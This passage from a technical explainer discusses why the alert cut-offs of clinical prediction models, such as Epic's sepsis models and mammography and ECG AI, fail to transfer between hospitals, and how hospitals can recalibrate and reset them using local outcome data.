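| What differs | Usual sign |
|---|---|
| Prevalence alone | AUC, sensitivity and specificity hold; PPV changes; predicted odds are wrong by the same factor for everyone |
| Case mix | AUC and specificity change, often by department |
| Measurement or device | Scores shift for patients with and without the event on one device or at one site |
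| Coding of the outcome | The number of alerts stays the same, but the number of events changes |
| Treatment and testing habits | Performance drops when evaluators remove scores from after the first order; some patients lack a key test |
| Software version | The share of patients flagged jumps on the date of an update |

The cut-off that maximizes the Youden index does not depend on prevalence, because sensitivity and specificity do not. In the 29:1 hospital with similar patients, this cut-off is still the score that the model reports as a predicted risk of one in seven. If the best Youden cut-off for the same model differs between two hospitals by more than chance would explain, something other than prevalence has changed.

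### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). At a cut-off of 6, the model set off alerts in 18% of hospitalizations, with a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 12%. That cut-off was within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

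Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Billing codes also can't be used to tell whether a score rose before or after doctors had recognised the illness. Kamran and colleagues later showed at the same hospital that this timing matters a great deal for the model.

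A single hospital could have been an exception, so a later study compared nine, using more than 800,000 encounters from 2020 to 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis, and 0.72 at two where 4% to 5% did.

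Prevalence by itself does not change the AUC, so these results point to case mix. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less severely ill. The pattern was not perfect, since one hospital with a sepsis rate of 6.5% had an AUC of only 0.60, while another with a rate of 8.2% had an AUC of 0.70.

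The two Houston emergency departments used the same cut-off of 6 in 2023. Ostermayer and colleagues report a sensitivity of 14.7% and a specificity of 95.3% for sepsis within six hours of an alert. The Michigan sensitivity of 33% covers whole hospitalizations, so it is better compared with the Houston sensitivity over the whole encounter, which was 41.5%.

Neither Houston figure is a reliable measure of early warning. The six-hour calculation gives a sensitivity of 15%, but it counts 1,703 encounters that had both an alert and sepsis as false alarms, because the two were not within the window. Counting those encounters as missed cases instead lowers sensitivity to 10%. The whole-encounter calculation gives 42%, but it includes alerts that came after sepsis had begun. Excluding those alerts lowers sensitivity to about 21%. The sensitivity of one cut-off in one set of patients can therefore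 range from 10% to 42% depending on the calculation, so a comparison between hospitals can show whether a cut-off has failed to transfer only if sensitivity is calculated the same way in both.

Ostermayer and colleagues think their patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black and had low incomes, differed from those Epic used to develop the model. That may be true, but they did not report the alert's performance by race, and the sepsis rate did not differ significantly between racial groups. They also mention that Epic used a different definition of sepsis.

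### The meta-analysis and Epic's reply

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the published tests of several Epic models. The sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), and the whole interval lies below the range Epic reported. Epic also reported higher AUCs than the pooled ones for its readmission model (0.73 against 0.70) and its End-of-Life Care Index, which predicts death within the next year or so (0.89 against 0.76).

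The average for sepsis, 0.65, is a poor guide to what any particular hospital would find. It combines eleven sets of results, nine from the nine-hospital study and two from the University of Michigan, where the study periods overlapped. The results differed widely, and about 99.7% of the variation between them reflected real differences rather than chance.

An Epic spokesperson replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies had tested first-generation models. The current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital's data, and the company already advises customers to validate models locally. The spokesperson was right about the version, because all the sepsis results in the meta-analysis came from the first model. However, more than 100 organisations were still using that model in August 2025. Tests of the second model help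 to show whether local adaptation lets the same cut-off work in different hospitals.

### Epic's second model at four health systems

All four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues had tuned the second model on their own past patients before switching it on. It beat the first model at every site. The first model's AUC at the same hospitals was 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV was 7% to 14% at 60% sensitivity, about half that of the new one. But the score needed to reach that sensitivity still varied widely:

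| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

Michigan would find far fewer than 60% of sepsis cases if it used Emory's cut-off of 37. Emory would find more cases if it used Michigan's cut-off of 14, but it would also get many more false alarms. Some of this is expected, because local tuning gives each hospital a slightly different model, so the same patient could receive different scores. Tuning can improve how a model ranks patients, but it does not put the hospitals' scores on a common scale.

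Prevalence explains little of the difference in PPV. Michigan had the second-highest prevalence but the lowest PPV, while MetroHealth had a higher PPV with less than half of Michigan's prevalence. An alert raised the odds that a patient had sepsis by a factor of about 3.5 in Michigan and about 15 at MetroHealth. If MetroHealth's alerts had been only as informative as Michigan's, its PPV would have been about 6% instead of 20%. MetroHealth resembles the invented hospital with many extra healthy patients. Its patients without sepsis had a median stay of about five hours, compared with 17 hours in Michigan.

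Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital, which tends to be more complex. The two sites with the lowest AUCs were large specialist centres, where more of the sepsis began after the patient had left the emergency department. Four sites are too few to separate this explanation from others.

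Testing habits also affected the share of sepsis cases the cut-off caught. Epic advises customers to ignore scores from the first hour if a complete blood count is not yet available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis encounters at Emory and 30% in Michigan. With them excluded, sensitivity was 60% at both hospitals. Counting them as missed cases would lower it to 54% at Emory and 42% in Michigan.

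### Retinal cameras, mammography machines and ECGs

A cut-off can also fail on images from a new source, even though a photograph, unlike a hospital record, does not depend on when a doctor orders a test. In *ORDER-DR*, Sheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a system to grade photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. They used a public collection called APTOS 2019 and chose a cut-off meant to catch at least 95% of the eyes that need referral. On held-out APTOS images, the cut-off had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 92%. On 1,744 images from another public collection, Messidor-2, sensitivity was 43% and specificity was 98%. The system missed 262 of 457 eyes with disease there, on average over three training runs.

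Sensitivity fell and specificity rose on Messidor-2, so the system must have given lower scores to the new images in general. The lower prevalence of disease in Messidor-2 cannot alone explain the fall in sensitivity. By its default rule, the system graded 86% of the images as free of disease, but only 58% were. The average gap between predicted and observed risk rose from 5 to 16 percentage points. Differences in the cameras, the image quality and the human graders' standards may all have contributed, but the study did not separate their effects.

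The ranking got worse too, with the AUC falling from 0.976 to 0.861. Moving the cut-off would therefore recover only part of the loss. If the scores were normally distributed, catching 94% of diseased eyes in Messidor-2 would mean referring roughly half of the eyes that don't need referral. Sheng and colleagues describe the result as a "high-specificity operating profile", but the screening test misses more than half of the cases.

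In mammography, by contrast, a cut-off failed while the ranking held up. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's system silently at two London screening services over the winter of 2023–24, with cut-offs set using mammograms from about 2016. After two weeks, the system was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. When Kelly and colleagues raised the cut-offs, recall fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, but the second figure was still well above their target of at most two percentage points over the human reader. The AUC was 0.98 in both the old data and the new.

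They attribute the change to newer machines, human readers who had become more selective, and differences in the women screened. In the older data, the system had already recalled more of the women imaged on a newer Hologic model (10.9%) than of those imaged on its predecessor (6.3%). The two models imaged different women, so the machine may not account for the whole difference.

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) compared three makes of machine within one Swiss programme, using 22,673 mammograms and a commercial AI system that scores each from 0 to 100. The best cut-off by the Youden index was 23 for all machines together, but 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips.

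| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at the shared cut-off of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Flagged at the machine's own cut-off | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity at the machine's own cut-off | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

Radiologists had found cancer at similar rates on the Siemens and Philips machines, but the AI scores were about ten points lower on Philips images, even after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density and other characteristics. An executive of the company that makes the system said its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

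The evidence that Philips machines need their own cut-off is much stronger than the evidence for the exact cut-offs. Only 35 women imaged on Philips machines and 21 imaged on GE machines had cancer, and the researchers chose and tested each cut-off on the same women. On GE images, the system found the same cancers at a cut-off of 30 as at 23. Even with a separate cut-off for Philips images, it missed almost a quarter of the cancers on them, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for the system.

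A Swedish study of detecting heart attacks from ECGs appears to show the same problem, but the evidence is weaker. In *Multimodal deep learning for acute myocardial infarction detection from 12-lead electrocardiogram*, Gupta, Hilgendorf and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on data from two hospitals and tested it on a third, rotating so that each of the three was the test hospital once. The AUC was between 0.80 and 0.85, and the cut-offs that maximised Youden's index were 0.34, 0.45 and 0.50. The highest cut-off was at a hospital where patients were 72 on average, about 12 years older than at the other two, which suggests a difference in case mix. However, each test used a separately trained network, and the cut-off that maximises Youden's index can vary by chance. The study did not test a cut-off from one hospital in another.

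### Models that travelled well

Some cut-offs do hold up. Ozek, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, trained a model to detect weak pumping of the heart from an ECG, with an ultrasound measurement as the reference. They fixed a cut-off of 0.45 and applied it to 4,092 patients at three sites that had contributed nothing to its development:

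| | Development sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 8.71% | 8.72% |
| AUC | 0.880 | 0.878 |
| Sensitivity | 82.9% | 81.2% |
| Specificity | 80.4% | 81.0% |
| PPV | 28.7% | 29.1% |

The cut-off still worked at the new sites even though the model's raw risks were much too high, averaging 28% where fewer than 9% of patients had the condition. Ozek and colleagues had inflated the scores by giving extra weight to the rarer class in training, but a cut-off chosen on inflated scores works wherever the scores are equally inflated. A correction fitted at the development sites also worked at the new ones, lowering the average predicted risk to 8.6%.

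The test was fairly mild because each new site belonged to one of the three health systems that had supplied the training data, and the prevalence was almost identical. The average also hides differences between the sites. Sensitivity was 89% at one and 77% and 78% at the other two, a larger gap than chance would usually produce with about 110 to 125 cases at each.

A model's ranking of patients often holds up better at a new hospital than its cut-off does. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts unplanned intensive care or death, had a pooled AUC of 0.79 in the meta-analysis by Patel, Crusco and colleagues, almost the same as the 0.80 in Epic's own tests. Sepsis Watch also kept a high AUC outside the health system that developed it. In the epilepsy study, the models from Tanzania and Ghana had AUCs of 0.89 and 0.90 at their home sites and 0.92 elsewhere. Performance often falls at other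 sites, but not always, because a model can look worse at home if the local patients are unusually hard to tell apart.

### One cut-off for different groups of patients

The differences that upset a cut-off between hospitals also exist between patients in the same hospital. Tuttle and colleagues broke down their results for Epic's second model by age, with the same cut-off of 25 for everyone at Tufts:

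| | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of sepsis | 0.7% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Hospitalizations flagged | 1% | 10% | 35% |
| Sensitivity | 35.2% | 58.9% | 67.1% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 91.1% | 67.8% |
| PPV | 22.9% | 15.6% | 13.7% |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The cut-off missed 35 of the 54 sepsis cases among the youngest patients. Among the oldest, it missed a smaller share but set off more than 2,300 false alarms. The PPV was highest for the youngest patients. If the groups had differed only in prevalence, the PPV would have been lowest for the youngest, and sensitivity would have been the same in every group. Older patients have more chronic illness, which probably raises their scores whether or not they have sepsis. Longer stays may also raise their peak scores.

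Age had a similar effect on the ECG model of Ozek and colleagues. Its specificity was 89% in patients under 60 and 72% in those over 75, although prevalence was nearly the same. At Tufts, differences in sensitivity by race were smaller, with a range of 57% to 63%. The sepsis model gave false alerts for 15% of white patients without sepsis and 6% of Black patients without sepsis, although Tuttle and colleagues call its performance similar across racial groups.

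Even a perfectly calibrated model can catch a smaller share of cases in young patients than in older ones, so this gap alone may not justify lowering the cut-off for young patients until the shares match. Suppose the invented model gives correct risks to two age groups, an older one with 100 events among 700 patients and a younger one with 100 events among 3,000, and separates patients equally well in both. At a cut-off of one in seven, it finds 80 of the older group's events but only 46 of the younger group's, because fewer young patients reach that risk.

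Raising the younger group's sensitivity to 80% would require a cut-off of about 3.3%. That would find 34 more events but add 470 false alarms, or about 14 for each extra event, though the hospital accepts at most six. A younger patient with a 5% risk would get an alert while an older patient with a 10% risk would not. If acting on an alert does the same good and harm at any age, this difference is hard to justify to the older patient.

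A shared cut-off therefore treats groups evenly when the same score means the same risk in each. As a rough estimate from the Tufts figures, if scores in each age group followed normal distributions with equal spread, a peak score of exactly 25 would correspond to a sepsis risk of about 10% in patients under 34 and 7% in those over 69. The estimate for the younger group is based on 19 detected cases, so the difference may be due to chance. But the estimates suggest that the shared cut-off treats the age groups much more evenly than sensitivities of 35% and 67% imply.

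Separate cut-offs are most justified when a model gives wrong risks to one group. If a score of 25 means a 10% risk for one group and 3% for another, a single cut-off already applies a different risk threshold to each group, and separate cut-offs would remove the difference. Blum and colleagues did essentially this for the mammography machines. Separate cut-offs are also reasonable when the harms and benefits differ, for example if the treatment is more dangerous for frail patients. In that case, frailty itself is usually a better basis for the cut-off than age.

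Hospitals may also have reason to consider sensitivity even when the predicted risks appear correct, because they can check calibration only against the cases they record. The usual research definition of sepsis requires orders for cultures and antibiotics, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out patients who never received treatment. If doctors tend to overlook sepsis in some group, the group's recorded rate will be too low, and a model that underestimates the group's risk will look well calibrated. Lowering the cut-off might then find real cases, but showing this would require better records.

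The practical objection to separate cut-offs for each group is that groups have few events. The 35% sensitivity among young patients at Tufts was measured on 54 cases, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 49%, and a cut-off fitted to so few cases might easily make things worse. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points would take 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or 10,000 to 15,000 mammograms, in each group. Dividing patients by age, sex and ethnicity together would multiply the number of groups. Kelly and colleagues also found that British screening services often record ethnicity incompletely.

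A hospital should therefore start by comparing predicted and observed risks near the cut-off in each group, and use separate cut-offs only where the gap is too large to be due to chance. If the predicted risks are accurate but the model still misses many cases in one group, as the invented model does among the young, lowering the cut-off will catch more of them only by adding false alarms. To catch more without adding false alarms, the hospital needs a model with better information about that group.

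## Resetting the cut-off for a new hospital

The hospital with a 29:1 ratio and similar patients can keep its model, because only the predicted risks are wrong. It can repair them and then apply its cut-off to the repaired values. The steps are:

1. Collect the model's scores and the outcomes of local patients, using definitions fixed in advance.
2. Check the ranking with the AUC. If the model barely separates local patients with and without the event, a new cut-off will not help.
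3. Compare predicted with observed risks, overall and near the planned cut-off.
4. Repair the risks with the lightest correction that removes the error.
5. Apply the cut-off that the harms and benefits justify, and test the result on patients who played no part in the repair.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which covers 30 medical imaging tasks, also puts recalibration before the choice of decision rule. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats an older rule to measure a model's performance in the new data before updating it.

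### Four repairs, from lightest to heaviest

The simplest correction is to estimate the calibration intercept on the hospital's own patients and add it to every patient's log-odds, as *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* did for stroke patients. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same correction as choosing the intercept shift that makes the average predicted risk equal the observed event rate. The correction needs only local scores and outcomes, and fewer events than the other corrections because it estimates only one number. It cannot fix a model whose predicted risks are too high for some patients and too low for others.

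Overfitting usually makes a model's risks too extreme. *Logistic recalibration* corrects this by estimating a slope as well:

log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the predicted risk

If *b* is 0.6, two patients whose predicted log-odds differ by 2 end up 1.2 apart. To estimate *b* well, the hospital needs events among patients at low, medium and high predicted risk. Because the equation is a straight line, it cannot correct a model that is wrong only at medium predicted risk.

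*Isotonic regression* can follow such a curve. It sorts local patients by predicted risk and fits a step function that never decreases, giving everyone on a step the event rate observed there. The method needs many events. If a step has 20 patients and one event, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 25%. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) found, in simulations with known true risks, that isotonic regression gave worse risk estimates than either lighter repair, with both 100 and 500 local patients.

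None of these three repairs can improve the ranking. Suppose the model gives a risk of 20% to two kinds of patient at the new hospital, and the true risk is 10% for one kind and 30% for the other. A correction that uses only the score moves both to the same new value. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein, 2026) points out that only revising the model can fix errors among patients who share a score. Retraining does this by fitting the model's weights to local patients. It requires their full records as well as their scores, and many more events, and the hospital has to validate the new model from the beginning. Retraining also can't supply information that the hospital doesn't record.

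*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes a sequence of tests that can help choose among the original model, an intercept shift, a logistic recalibration and a full refit. In a small sample, though, the tests may miss a problem with the original model because there are too few events.

### The second hospital's new cut-off

The uncorrected model predicts about 315 events among the second hospital's 3,000 patients, but only 100 occur. The predicted odds are too high by a factor of 29/6, or 4.83, so the correction divides every patient's odds by 4.83, which subtracts 1.58 from the log-odds. A predicted risk of one in seven (14.3%) becomes one in 30 (3.3%).

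The hospital still wants to act at a true risk of one in seven, which is odds of 1/6. This corresponds to raw odds of 1/6 × 29/6, or 0.81, which is a raw score of about 45%.

| | Old cut-off | Reset cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score at the cut-off | 14.3% | 45% |
| True risk at the cut-off | 3.3% | 14.3% |
| Events found (of 100) | 80 | 46 |
| False alarms | 580 | 110 |
| Alerts per 3,000 patients | 660 | 156 |
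| Specificity | 80% | 96% |
| PPV | 12% | 30% |
| Net benefit | −0.006 | 0.009 |

The hospital can either alert at a raw score of 45% or correct the risks and keep the cut-off at one in seven. Correcting the risks is safer if anyone will read them.

Staff may dislike an alert that misses more than half of the events. The old cut-off found 34 more events, but each came with about 14 extra false alarms, and the hospital accepts only six. If staff would accept 14, then one in seven was the wrong cut-off and the hospital should change it openly. The reset alert is also less useful than the original was at the first hospital, with a net benefit of 28% of the highest possible value compared with 60% there. Only a model that separates patients better could close that gap.

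### Shortcuts that skip the repair

A hospital might instead choose the cut-off that gives the sensitivity reported elsewhere. At the second hospital, the old cut-off already gives that sensitivity, 80%, so this method would leave the harmful alert unchanged.

Another shortcut is to flag a fixed share of patients. Namaganda, Gennatas and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting HIV viral non-suppression in Uganda*, used the records of 33,384 people at 11 clinics to predict who had uncontrolled virus despite treatment. They reasoned that clinics could give extra attention to about 5% of patients, and set the cut-off at the top 5% of risks in the training data, which was 17.7% for their main model. Among 6,677 test patients, 6.5% of whom had uncontrolled virus, it flagged 325. The PPV was 34% and the sensitivity 25.5%. (Their discussion says that flagging 5% would capture over 30% of cases, which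 does not match their results.)

Flagging the top 5% of patients works poorly when the event rate differs between clinics or changes over time. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the odds of uncontrolled virus in Mbale were 1.65 times those at the reference clinic, while in Mbarara they were 0.58 times. If each clinic flagged its own top 5%, a patient in Mbale could go without the extra counselling that a patient at the same risk would get in Mbarara. Namaganda and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold at each site. At the invented second hospital, flagging the top 5% would send 150 alerts, which happens to be close to the 156 justified by the harms. At the first hospital, it would send 35 alerts and find 28 of the 100 events.

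Namaganda and colleagues also tried a cut-off meant to catch at least 95% of cases, and it flagged all 6,677 people. They probably chose the lowest cut-off with a sensitivity of at least 95%, which always flags everyone. They describe the result as unavoidable when high sensitivity is required at a low prevalence, but prevalence does not determine sensitivity. The useful cut-off is the highest one that reaches 95%. With normally distributed scores and the study's AUC of 0.76, it would flag about three quarters of patients.

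Copying a percentile from another hospital can be worse than leaving the cut-off unchanged. The first hospital's alert flags the top 28.6% of patients. Flagging the same share at the second hospital produces 857 alerts, 771 of them false, and lowers net benefit from −0.006 to −0.014. Copying a percentile works better when the patients are similar and only the scale of the scores has changed, for example after a software update. *Hierarchical biomarker thresholding* (Debeaupuis, 2025) uses quantiles this way to reconcile scores from different methods and sites.

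### Adjusting for prevalence without outcomes

Sometimes a hospital knows how common the event is before it has linked any outcomes to scores. Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*, predict whether an infection will resist an antibiotic before the laboratory has results, using data from four American medical centres. Many hospitals already publish summaries of local resistance rates. A user can enter the local rate, and the software shifts the prediction:

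local log-odds = model's log-odds − log-odds of the training prevalence + log-odds of the local prevalence

To test this, the researchers trained models on three centres and applied them to the fourth. The average gap between predicted and observed risk shrank in 15 of 20 centre–model pairings, and its mean fell from 4.4 to 3.3 percentage points. Where prevalence differed by at least three percentage points, the mean fell from 6.1 to 3.7. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test patients' actual resistance rate, whereas a hospital would have to rely on the previous year's rate.

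The formula assumes that patients with the event look the same in both places, and that patients without it do too. This is most plausible when the disease produces the measurements. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives the example of diseases causing symptoms. The assumption is less plausible for inputs such as age. At the other 29:1 hospital, where the extra patients are all healthy, the predicted risks are already correct. Entering the local prevalence into the formula would still divide the odds by 4.83, so the alert would find 46 events instead of 80 and net benefit would fall from 0.020 to 0.014. Fitting the intercept to local outcomes would barely change it, because the average predicted risk already matches the event rate.

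Other methods estimate the prevalence itself from unlabelled scores. Zhang (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, names two main approaches. *Expectation-maximization* starts with a guess at the prevalence, shifts all the risks to fit it, takes their average as the next guess and repeats until the guess settles. The confusion-matrix approach works backwards from the share of patients flagged:

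prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The second hospital flags 22% of its patients at the old cut-off. With the first hospital's sensitivity of 80% and false positive rate of 20%, the estimated prevalence is (0.22 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 3.3%, which matches the true prevalence. But the first hospital measured its false positive rate on only 600 patients, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 23%. That uncertainty alone makes any prevalence from zero to about 8% plausible. At the hospital with the healthy extra patients, the alert flags 6.7%, and the formula gives a prevalence of −22%, which is impossible, so the assumption must be false.

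*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes these methods as a way to correct predictions, with their own assumptions and limits. A hospital could reasonably use one until outcomes are available.

### How many local events are enough

How precisely the cut-off can be reset depends mainly on the number of events. The table gives approximate 95% ranges for the second hospital, based on the invented score distributions.

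| | 50 events | 200 events |
|---|---|---|
| Patients needed at 29:1 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Raw cut-off, after an intercept shift | 37% to 52% | 41% to 48% |
| True risk at which staff would act | 11% to 19% | 12% to 16% |
| Calibration slope, if the true value is 1 | 0.79 to 1.21 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Sensitivity, if measured at 80% | 67% to 89% | 74% to 85% |

With 50 events, the hospital could choose a cut-off anywhere from 37%, which would produce 215 alerts per 3,000 patients, to 52%, which would produce 111. Net benefit would be about 0.009 at either end, because it changes slowly near the best cut-off. So 50 events are enough to make a harmful alert useful here, but not to predict how many alerts it will produce. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Riley, 2025) reports a similar result for a model of deterioration in COVID-19 patients,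 where judging net benefit required considerably fewer patients than measuring calibration precisely.

Large errors show up quickly. Ebrahim and colleagues give the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average error of δ in the predicted risks:

*n* = 7.85 × average of *p*(1 − *p*) / δ²

where *p* is each patient's predicted risk. At the second hospital, the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.07 and the predicted risks are 7.2 percentage points too high on average, so about 105 patients would be enough. An error of one point would take about 5,500.

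Recalibrating on too few patients can make a model's risk estimates worse. Ebrahim tested logistic recalibration on real data in which the event rate changed between populations. For a sepsis outcome that went from 4.9% to 19%, fitting on 500 local patients cut the average error from 12–14 percentage points to about 3, and fitting on 100 helped less. In simulations where the event rate had not changed, fitting on 100 patients usually made the risks worse, and even fitting on 500 made them slightly worse for models developed on 3,000 patients. Ebrahim recommends at least 500 local patients when the population differs. But 500 patients include about 95 events at a sepsis rate of 19%, and only about 17 at a 29:1 ratio of non-events to events. A hospital with a rare outcome should therefore check how many events its sample contains, as well as how many patients.

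A hospital can also measure the uncertainty in its cut-off directly with a *bootstrap*. It samples its own patients with replacement to get a new set of the same size, resets the cut-off, and repeats this many times. Debeaupuis resamples whole patients because repeated measurements from one patient are not independent, and tracks how often the decision for a patient changes.

A new hospital needs enough events to test the result as well as to correct the risks. Li and colleagues divided lung cancer patients, about 23% of whom had the event, into separate groups for correcting the risks, setting thresholds and testing the result. After the correction, a rule that cleared low-risk patients without human review needed fewer reviews, but partly because it cleared some patients who had the event. A stricter rule, with a separate threshold for patients with the event, sent nearly everyone for review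 because there were too few events to justify clearing more patients. To guarantee that it includes 90% of events, the stricter rule needs at least nine events in the group used to set the threshold. A cut-off based on harms and benefits needs less data, because the hospital only has to divide its patients into two groups, one for correcting the risks and one for testing.

### Evidence that repair works

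Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues tested 104 published models on patients from clinical trials, in 158 validations (*Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, 2022). The median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64, and about half of the loss came from the narrower range of patients in the trials. For 132 validations, they also compared the model's net benefit with the better of treating everyone and treating no one, and the table shows how many models did worse.

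| | At half the event rate | At the event rate | At twice the event rate | Anywhere between half and twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72 | 10 | 58 | 120 |
| Intercept shifted | 64 | 0 | 53 | 97 |
| Intercept and slope adjusted | 25 | 0 | 26 | 70 |
| All weights re-estimated | 23 | 0 | 29 | 63 |

Shifting the intercept removed all the harm at a cut-off equal to the local event rate but little of it at other cut-offs. Adjusting the slope made much more difference at those cut-offs, because most of the models gave risks that were too extreme (the median slope was 0.64). This matters for the second hospital, whose cut-off of 14.3% is more than four times its event rate. The example assumes a slope of 1 for this hospital, but a real hospital would have to check its slope.

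Gulati and colleagues tested each update on the same patients they had used to fit it, so the improvements are somewhat exaggerated. The last column may be too harsh, as they acknowledge, because it counts as harmful any model that does worse than the alternatives at even one cut-off in the range.

Retraining helped in a Dutch study of Pacmed Critical, a commercial model that predicts whether patients will die or return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. The model had an AUC of 0.78 in Amsterdam, where its developers built it. De Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, tested it in Leiden, where 577 of 10,052 admissions (5.7%) were followed by readmission or death. Its AUC there was 0.72, and retraining on Leiden patients raised it to 0.79. A version trained only on admissions from 2011 to 2015 did equally well on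 patients from 2018 and 2019, so the gain did not come from testing on training data.

The Leiden team compared the retrained model with an Amsterdam model that they had already recalibrated, so the difference in net benefit shows what retraining added. Per 100 patients, the retrained model's net benefit was 3.5 at a 5% cut-off and 1.5 at a 10% cut-off, against about 3 and about 1 for the recalibrated model. The team also added measures of severity and the patient's specialty as inputs, which may explain some of the gain.

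*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* updated a model repeatedly over time and found that retraining never did better than recalibration and often needed much more data to do as well. In Leiden, however, the model's ranking had got worse, which recalibration could not have fixed. A hospital whose AUC has not fallen has much less reason to retrain.

### Local tuning or one locked cut-off

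There are good arguments against letting every hospital set its own cut-off. With one locked cut-off, every hospital uses the same alert that the trial tested, and an auditor can compare hospitals directly. If each hospital has its own, a difference in missed cases could come from the patients, the care or the cut-off. Local estimates are also noisy, so two identical hospitals with 50 events each could easily choose raw cut-offs of 40% and 50%. De Hond and colleagues add that highly tailored models take a lot of work to build and maintain, which limits how widely hospitals can use them. Some locked cut-offs also work well at new hospitals, as the one for Ozek and colleagues' ECG model did.

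Local tuning can also build a hospital's own mistakes into the alert. If doctors overlook many sepsis cases, recalibrating to their records lowers the predicted risks, and the alert will miss more of the cases they overlook.

A locked score may not mean the same thing at two hospitals, as with the two invented hospitals and the four that tuned Epic's second sepsis model. An auditor who compares such hospitals at the same score is comparing different decisions.

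It is better to lock the true risk at which staff act and the method of recalibration. Each hospital can then have its own raw-score cut-off but still act at the same true risk, unless it can show that its harms or benefits are different. The model can often stay the same too. When Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues added the patient's hospital as an input to their pooled model, the median AUC changed by less than 0.001, although all four hospitals had contributed training data.

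To keep such a system open to audit, each hospital would record the model version, the dates and number of events behind its correction, the fitted intercept and slope, and the old and new raw cut-offs. An auditor could then apply the shared cut-off to the same scores to see what the local change did. A hospital with very few events should keep the shared cut-off until its data show a clear error. Any hospital has to check that medical device rules allow the change before making it.

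## Running the alert safely: trial period, monitoring and rules

The invented hospital chose its cut-off using old records. It does not yet know whether the live data feed works, how many alerts a night shift will get, or whether patients will be better off. It can answer the first two questions before it shows staff any alerts.

### Silent running

In *silent running*, the model scores current patients and the hospital stores the scores without showing them to staff. Under the plan in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the clinical team uses the stored results to decide whether the model is ready. Silent running can quickly reveal a bad cut-off, as it did within two weeks at the London mammography services.

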